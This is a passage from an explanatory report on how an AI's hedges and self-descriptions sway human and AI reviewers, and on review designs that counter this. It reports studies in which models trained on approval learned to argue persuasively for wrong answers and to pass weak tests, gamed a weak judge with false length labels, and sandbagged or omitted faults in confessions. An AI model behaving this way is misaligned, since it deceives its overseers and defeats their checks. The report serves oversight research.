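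The quality ratings matter more for training. Cautious answers got the lowest ratings, and assertiveness correlated strongly with perceived quality (0.68), though better answers may also sound more assertive. The study's evidence on training itself is preliminary. Llama 2, which its developer had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality, but the models differed in many other ways. *Relying on the Unreliable* found a similar pattern within model families. Models used more strengthening words than hedges after RLHF, while versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengthening words.

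People can also give low ratings to behaviour that makes an AI more accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared a chatbot's default behaviour with an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy above agreement. When a simulated user pressed for wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the default version 59.6%. In conversations with real people, the objective version got lower ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust. It was also instructed to point out problems in people's reasoning and to hold its position unless they gave a good reason to change it, so people may have disliked being contradicted. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalise the behaviour that made the chatbot more accurate.

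### How model judges treat hedging

The penalty remains when models replace people as judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a leading AI conference and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. They instructed it to leave the methods, results and scope of the claims unchanged. Six other models then reviewed the versions one at a time. In the table, "accepted" means that the score was above the researchers' acceptance threshold.

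| Model judge | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

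The remaining papers got the same score in both versions. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL gave such high scores that their decisions rarely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have rejected about a fifth of the papers because of tone alone.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the weakest preference. Counting each tie as half a win, its cautious versions won about 45% of the comparisons, the same rate as the unpopular preface in the earlier example. If a developer trained a model on those verdicts with β at 0.1, the model's use of a cautious style would fall from 10% of the time to about 2%.

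Hedges seem to matter more than emphasis here too. Cautious versions scored below the original papers with all six judges, but confident versions scored significantly above them with only two. When the researchers edited the confident versions sentence by sentence for three of the judges, adding hedges lowered the scores from all three, while removing emphatic words significantly lowered them from only one.

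Some of the penalty may be deserved. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and they scored 0.895 on an automatic check of factual consistency, compared with 0.965 for the confident versions. The hedges themselves caused part of that difference, since the cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and emphatic words before checking. But a judge could reasonably score "we show" and "our results may suggest" differently, because they are different claims.

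Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified*, found the same preference in simulated job interviews. Seven models graded answers meant to have the same content and detail, with and without phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". On a five-point scale, hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. The models listed missing detail as a fault in 60 of 66 assessments of hedged interviews and 53 of 66 assessments of confident ones.

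### When modesty might win

All of this evidence concerns hedges or a hesitant tone throughout an answer. None of these tests added only "I am new to this" to a finished piece of AI work, so it is unknown whether work with that preface would win more or fewer than half of its comparisons. The results for hedges suggest that it would win fewer with the reward models and model judges tested so far. The best reason to expect it to win more is that Khadpe and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot with a low-competence label more kindly, though only after good service.

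Developers could also reward modesty by accident. Suppose a company wants candid reports and gives its graders a checklist with the item "acknowledges limitations". A grader can tick that box in a second after reading "I may have missed things", but has to open the sources to check whether the report names the right limitation. The stock phrase earns the same point as a truthful account and is easier to produce. A model trained with this checklist on reports and with ordinary preference ratings on short answers could learn to put empty disclaimers in its reports and to sound too confident in its short answers.

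### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training for approval can make errors harder to catch. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then judged whether the story answers were correct, with three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

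For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences about chatbot responses. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which they chose to imitate how people check code.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
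| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved more of their outputs. The reviewers weren't checking less. They used the full three minutes on story questions before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewer wrote.

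The models learned to be persuasive, and the study shows that training can change how well people detect errors as well as how highly they rate the work. It did not examine whether modesty was one of the models' methods.

How far that result applies to ordinary training is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that training had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could score how an argument sounded but could not check it.

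The three researchers reran the training for the general reward with a newer model, the full stories and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but they no longer saw the reward rise as accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the specific reward or the programming experiment, where the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how much this experiment shows about standard training.

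The criticism doesn't undermine the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained, but it points to a different likely cause. A reward model that can't see the story has a d′ close to zero, meaning it can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model can improve its score only by changing how its answers sound. When the reward model could see the story, it rewarded correct answers more.

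### Repairing the reward

One remedy is to remove the bias from the reward model. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers h, for matching answers with and without a hedge. The average difference between the two gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then subtracted that direction before the model calculated its score:

h_new = h − α(p · h)p

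Here p has length 1, p · h measures how much of the hedging direction is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. With α at 1, the reward models penalised hedges less. They then favoured plain answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong, which is roughly the pattern required for truthful hedging. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

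The same method gave mixed results on the confidence labels. For one reward model, removing the whole direction for each label raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because it removed useful information along with the bias. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would make the model's hedges more truthful.

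Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty instead. They calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from making a habit more common. For the preface that wins 55% of comparisons, the deduction is 0.20, which cancels its advantage and keeps its use at 10%. The method needs software that can reliably recognise the habit, and a model could learn a form of modesty that the software misses. A flat deduction also can't make the preface more truthful, because the model would keep using it in 10% of reports with no pressure to choose the reports where it is true.

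### Scoring the disclosure separately

Both repairs leave the disclosure inside the answer, where it competes with everything else that graders like. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward disclosure separately. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output called a "confession". In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep the points for the task and get more for admitting it.

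OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so it is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

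In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might confess even to a judge it could fool. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but if the model confesses honestly, it can point to the exact line where it cheated, and the judge can easily check that. The model gets more reward for an honest confession than for a lie if the honest one convinces the judge more than half the time.

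One test used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions of its failures, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Checking a sentence that the model has already identified as wrong is much easier than finding that sentence unaided.

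This argument is weaker for faults that are serious but hard to explain. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of noticing that a confession omits a subtle fault, and a 10% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of the fault and marking it wrong. If the penalty is the same in both cases, omitting the fault earns more reward on average, and the model can fill the space with trivial admissions. Barak and colleagues report a result that may be evidence of this. Training improved confessions on most tests but seemed to worsen them on a sandbagging test, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit.

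Confessions also can't reveal what a model doesn't know. According to OpenAI, most of the missed failures came from real confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. In the supplier report, a confession might reveal that the AI never opened two of the filings, but it wouldn't mention the inflated revenue if the AI believed the figure. Because the format is fixed, a model may also answer honestly about the instructions it lists but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

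*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the further concern that training the same model to answer and to confess could in theory make its ordinary answers worse. The paper's method puts the honest reporting in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the model does its main work, so training those weights can't change how the model answers.

OpenAI called its work a proof of concept, and tested whether the confessions were accurate rather than what reviewers did after reading them. If a company pasted each confession at the top of the report and then trained the model on reviewers' ratings of the whole document, the confession would again affect the answer's grade, and the model could learn to confess whatever reviewers rewarded.

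## Designing evaluations that control for self-description

To learn how reviewers respond when an AI admits a limitation, for example by writing "I am new to this", an experimenter has to change that statement and keep everything else the same. Few experiments have done this with finished AI work, but one would not be hard to design, and a company could run a small version on its own reviewers.

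### One report, four openings

The experimenter starts with AI-written supplier reports that experts have corrected, then writes a wrong version of selected passages in each report. For example, a revenue figure might be ten times too high, or a citation might lead to a source that doesn't support the sentence. Half of the reviewers read the wrong version of a given passage, and half read the right one. If they object to both equally often, they are reacting to how odd the passage looks, not to the error. Some errors should be visible on the page and others only in the sources, because a preface about the AI's limitations might make reviewers read more suspiciously without getting them to open the sources.

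All the reviewers know that an AI wrote the report. The experimenter randomly gives each of them one of four openings.

| Group | First line of the report |
|---|---|
| None | No line; the report starts with its first heading |
| Neutral | "I am an AI system, and this report covers the last three years." |
| Modest | "I am an AI system with little experience of reports like this." |
| Boastful | "I am an AI system with outstanding expertise in reports like this." |

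The modest line leaves out "may have missed things", which is a general disclaimer. A fifth group could get that phrase alone.

Any opening sentence in the AI's voice might change how people read, whatever it says, so the fair comparison for the modest line is the neutral line. If the modest and boastful lines both reduce the number of errors caught, reviewers are probably responding mainly to the AI rating itself at all, not to its modesty.

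Reviewers mark every passage they object to, say what is wrong with it, and then grade the report. Software logs which sources they open and for how long. The marks are used to calculate d′ (how well reviewers tell wrong passages from right ones) and c (how much evidence they need before objecting). Different reactions to the AI's statement of its limitations should produce different patterns in these measures.

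| How reviewers take the modest line | Sources opened | d′ | c | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a reason to go easy | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |
| As a sign that the AI knows its limits | Fewer | Lower | Higher | Same or higher |
| As a warning | More | Higher | Lower | Same or lower |

A study that recorded only c could not tell the first two rows apart, although a company would respond to them quite differently.

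Every group gets the same errors, so the modest line carries no information about the quality of the work, and the experiment measures only the effect of the words. It doesn't show whether a truthful warning helps. To test that, the experimenter could put the line mostly on the reports with the most errors and compare the results with those from reports where it appeared at random.

### How many judgements it takes

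Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors after the neutral line, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a fall to 70% after the modest one. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means that a real fall of this size would produce a significant result four times out of five. The number of judgements of seeded errors needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

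where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of errors caught. With 0.80 and 0.70, n is about 290. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,090, so a study with 290 judgements per group that found nothing could easily have missed a fall of five points.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if each came from a different person. In practice each reviewer judges several errors, and a careful reviewer tends to catch most of them. The experimenter therefore has to multiply n by

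1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of seeded errors per reviewer and ρ is how alike one reviewer's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical).

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.1 | Reviewers per group if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 | 291 |
| 5 | 82 | 128 |
| 10 | 56 | 108 |
| 20 | 43 | 98 |

With ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the four groups need 224 reviewers in total. Raising the number of errors to 20 saves few reviewers, and 20 errors in a ten-page report would make any reviewer suspicious, so it makes sense to spread the errors over several reports.

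Errors also differ in how hard they are to catch, often by more than reviewers differ in skill. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 106 people each judge an AI's answers to 48 questions. In their statistical model, the variation between questions was about three times as large as the variation between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29). The results of an experiment with only five different errors might therefore reflect those particular errors more than the effect of the AI's modesty, however many reviewers took part.

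Reviewers also have to judge many correct passages so that the evaluation can measure false alarms. If the modest line only makes the baseline reviewer more lenient, a fall in errors caught from 80% to 70% comes with a fall in false alarms from 20% to about 12%. If it makes the reviewer less perceptive and leaves response bias (c) at zero, false alarms rise to 30%. Detecting the fall to 12% takes about 360 judgements of correct passages per group, which is easy to arrange because most of a report is correct.

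The experimenter should name the main comparison in advance, in this case the modest self-description against the neutral one. Testing three comparisons with a standard correction for multiple tests would raise the required sample size from 290 to about 390.

AI reviewers make this much easier. A model has no memory of its last attempt, so it can judge the same report under all four openings, and the experimenter can compare its verdicts on each report. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used this approach with models that looked for security flaws in short pieces of program code, changing only the accompanying notes. When false reassurances replaced true notes about 83 flawed pieces, one model changed its verdict from right to wrong on ten of them and from wrong to right on one. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but a comparison between two separate groups of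 83 would have needed a much bigger one.

### Taking the self-description out

In everyday review, the most direct control is to delete the self-description before the reviewer reads the report, so that the reviewer can't go easy on the AI for calling itself a beginner.

It is hard to remove an AI's self-description cleanly from its report on a supplier. "I am new to this" can be cut, but "estimated" in "estimated revenue" has to stay because it is part of the claim. One workable rule is to remove whatever the AI says about itself, its work or its confidence, and to keep whatever changes the meaning of a statement about the supplier. This rule would leave a hesitant tone in place, and rewriting the report to remove the tone could change its meaning. A program or someone other than the reviewer also has to make the cuts.

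Removing the AI's hedges also removes useful warnings. If the AI could not open two of the filings, the reviewer needs to know. In the earlier example of good hedging, a person who objected to every hedged output and accepted everything else unread would outperform the baseline reviewer. Deleting the hedges would discard the information that makes this possible.

Liu and Gao's results show the same drawback for a different kind of statement. One of their controls removed every note that described the code as safe. This did not help the model when the notes were false, and when they were true, the model found 10 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. The notes came from a code-analysis tool, not from an author describing its own work, but in both cases, removing a type of statement because it is sometimes misleading also removes the true ones.

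Evaluators can still withhold the AI's warnings about its limitations until the reviewer has formed a judgement.

### Judging before seeing

The best-known evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, and for each meal they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the meals.

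Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Three others were meant to make people think first. In one, people chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could revise their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| On meals the AI got wrong | Ordinary designs | Think-first designs | No AI |
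|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient and the best replacement | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The think-first designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, by a quarter, but people without AI still found the right ingredient nearly twice as often. Across all meals, including those the AI got right, the two types of design did about equally well (33% and 35% fully correct), and both did better than no AI (17%).

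The three think-first designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait.

The study also compared its two ordinary designs, one of which added a line giving the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure of its suggestion. This statement of uncertainty made no significant difference, but making people think before they saw or used the suggestion had a measurable effect.

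Participants rated the think-first designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Across all the AI designs, people who trusted or liked theirs more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong, so a company that chose its review software by asking reviewers what they prefer might choose badly. With the think-first designs, the share of fully correct answers on those meals rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient.

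Buçinca and colleagues held back the AI's answer. Someone reviewing a supplier report has to read the AI's work, and can put off reading only what the AI says about that work. Applying the study's result to self-descriptions is therefore an extrapolation. Having the reviewer look up the supplier's revenue in the accounts before opening the report would follow the experiment more closely.

### Research after the fact

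The study by Recchia and colleagues suggests why the order might matter even for conscientious people. The 106 participants were UK freelancers who had done well on a trial version of the task. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 gave an answer and an argument for it, and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is in effect a general disclaimer. They stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research.

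Each person did roughly 16 hours of checking in total. Afterward, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This held in both waves of the study, including the later one, which paid $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that once people had read the answer, they treated support for any of its claims as support for the whole answer.

Some of the extra confidence may have come from misleading web pages rather than bias. To separate the two, a study would need a large group that researched the same questions without knowing the AI's answer. This study had only ten such people. They averaged 73% accuracy, against 73–74% for the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two of the ten scored higher than all 106.

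If the researchers are right, telling a reviewer to check more after reading the report may strengthen whatever impression the report made. It would then be better to decide on the checks before the report arrives.

A reviewer who asks an AI what to check may get a plausible list that draws attention away from an error in its answer. In the study, half of the participants received a list of questions to research, written by the same AI that had given the answer. The list did not improve accuracy overall, and in the first wave people who had it were slightly but significantly less accurate (72% against 74%). People with the list moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right, but no less when it was wrong. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help.

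A different kind of help did better in an earlier experiment by the same team. They gave 192 people four questions each to discuss with an AI. Half first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This group was not more accurate overall, but it was more accurate when the AI was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. In the supplier review, this would mean reading the best case that the revenue figure is wrong alongside the case that it is right.

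### Two-stage review

These pieces can be combined into a procedure that keeps the warnings but limits their influence. In the first stage, the reviewer gets the report without its self-descriptions and does the checks that the company wrote down before anyone saw the report. For a supplier report, these might include comparing revenue, profit and debt with the accounts, and opening the source of every claim the purchase depends on. The reviewer then records any objections and gives a provisional grade against a fixed rubric.

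The checks should require an answer that the reviewer can only get from the evidence. "Write down the revenue in the accounts" is better than "Confirm that you checked the revenue", because some of the students Manzey and colleagues tested opened every reading they needed and still did not take in what the readings showed. A fixed list covers only the problems somebody thought of, so reviewers also need time to follow up anything else that looks wrong.

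In the second stage, the reviewer reads what the AI said about its limits. The reviewer can then add checks or raise new objections, but cannot drop a check because of a stated limit. They can withdraw an earlier objection only because of evidence, not because the AI is a beginner or has already apologised for the mistake.

The earlier example shows how this answers the objection to removal. The AI hedged 15 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones, and the baseline reviewer catches 16 of the wrong outputs in the first stage. If the reviewer misses hedged and unhedged errors equally often, three of the four missed errors are hedged. In the second stage, the reviewer rechecks the hedged outputs they had accepted, which are those three errors and about six right outputs. If the reviewer finds two of the three errors, they will have caught 18 wrong outputs instead of 16, with about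 nine extra checks.

With an AI that hedges half of its outputs at random, the reviewer would have to reopen about 34 outputs to get another look at two missed errors. Bad hedges therefore waste time, but they don't undo any of the work from the first stage. (The assumption about which errors the reviewer misses is generous. An error subtle enough to fool the reviewer may well have fooled the AI too, and then it won't have a hedge.)

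Besides taking extra time, the procedure may make reviewers less careful in the first stage if they know that a list of weak points is coming. The company can test for this by planting a few errors and counting how many the reviewer catches before seeing the list. A grade that rises between the stages without any new evidence is a direct sign of leniency. But a steady grade doesn't prove that the AI's words had no effect, because reviewers may be reluctant to change a grade they have already written down.

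### Keeping candour from costing too much

The rule that admitted limitations can only add checks stops an AI from using modesty to get a lighter review. But each admission makes more work for the reviewer and may lead to more objections, so training on reviewer approval would teach a model to admit no limitations. Scoring the disclosure separately from the work, as OpenAI does with confessions, reduces that pressure.

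In a random audit of unflagged work, someone picks passages at random from those without a warning after the AI has finished, and checks them thoroughly. The AI can't predict which passages will be checked, so leaving out a warning doesn't protect a weak one. Audits also test whether unflagged passages deserve the extra trust that people may give them.

A single audit can easily miss errors in unhedged outputs. In the example with good hedging, 77 outputs have no hedge and five of them are wrong. An audit of ten has a 51% chance of including at least one of the five, and an audit of 20 has a 79% chance. Figures where an error would be serious, such as the supplier's revenue, therefore belong on the fixed list of checks instead of being left to chance.

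Audits become more informative over many reports. If 30 randomly chosen passages are all correct, the error rate in unflagged work could still be as high as 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 300 passages without an error, that limit falls to about 1%. Most of the effort goes into checking passages that are already correct, so audits are easy to cut when a company is busy.

### When an AI does the reviewing

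Controls that help people may not carry over to AI reviewers. Liu and Gao tested several AI reviewers with notes that falsely claimed either that the code contained a safety check or that it lacked one. False reassurance lowered one model's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%, and four of seven other models' detection by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups tested.

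The models mostly failed to check the false reassurances. The model whose detection fell to 64% disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false reassurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%). Detection may also have fallen partly because the false reassurances replaced true warnings that could have guided the model.

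If AI reviewers treat self-descriptions the same way, "I compared the revenue with the accounts" is riskier than "I may have missed things", because the first gives the reviewer a reason to skip checking the revenue, while the second gives it a reason to look for errors.

Telling the model to be careful was less effective when the researchers tried it on new code than it had first appeared. The table shows the share of real flaws found when the notes were falsely reassuring.

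| Control and model | Code tested | Without the control | With the control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes reworded as "claims to verify" (DeepSeek) | Original set | 64% | 82% | 0.001 |
| Same control and model | New set | 38% | 45% | 0.30 |
| Separate check of each note (DeepSeek) | Development set | 59% | 72% | 0.032 |
| Same control and model | New set | 54% | 66% | 0.002 |
| Separate check of each note (Qwen) | New set | 78% | 84% | 0.13 |

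The researchers picked the rewording because it did best of four controls on the original set, so some of its apparent benefit was probably luck. Anyone who tries several prompts for a model judge and keeps the best one runs the same risk, which is a good reason to test it on new material.

The separate check worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, and a second call did the audit with a list of the notes that the code contradicted. Withholding the contradicted notes instead of listing them gained 6 points on the development set, compared with 13 for listing them. Knowing that a claim was false seems to help the auditor, which is another reason not to delete self-descriptions permanently. The separate check doubles the number of calls, and its gain with the second model was too small to be significant.

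Asking the model to commit to a verdict before it saw the notes raised detection by only about 5 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, and made true notes slightly more useful. Changing the order of reading may therefore not be enough for an AI reviewer, and a two-stage review probably also needs a separate step that checks the AI's statements about its work against the logs and sources.

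### What the EU AI Act requires

Lawmakers have also addressed automation bias, though mainly as something people should be aware of. Under the current text of the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on the output. These systems include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

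These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council of the EU press release on the amended law, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce because it is a state of mind. A single bad decision rarely proves that the person who made it was biased, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. In one example, a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. This breaches the provider's own fairness threshold, but the employer might still judge the process fair.

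They also see a considerable risk that providers will think posting a notice fulfills the duty, and argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. The evidence on disclaimers supports that worry. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid but still followed its wrong instructions, so they could have passed a test of awareness without overseeing the aid properly.

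Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a disputed decision as an experiment would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of past decisions. A provider or employer could instead test reviewers in advance by planting errors in the work they check. This would produce many decisions for which the right answer is known, and would show whether a warning changes what reviewers catch. The method would work for an inflated revenue figure, but not for the hiring example, where people disagree about what counts as an error.
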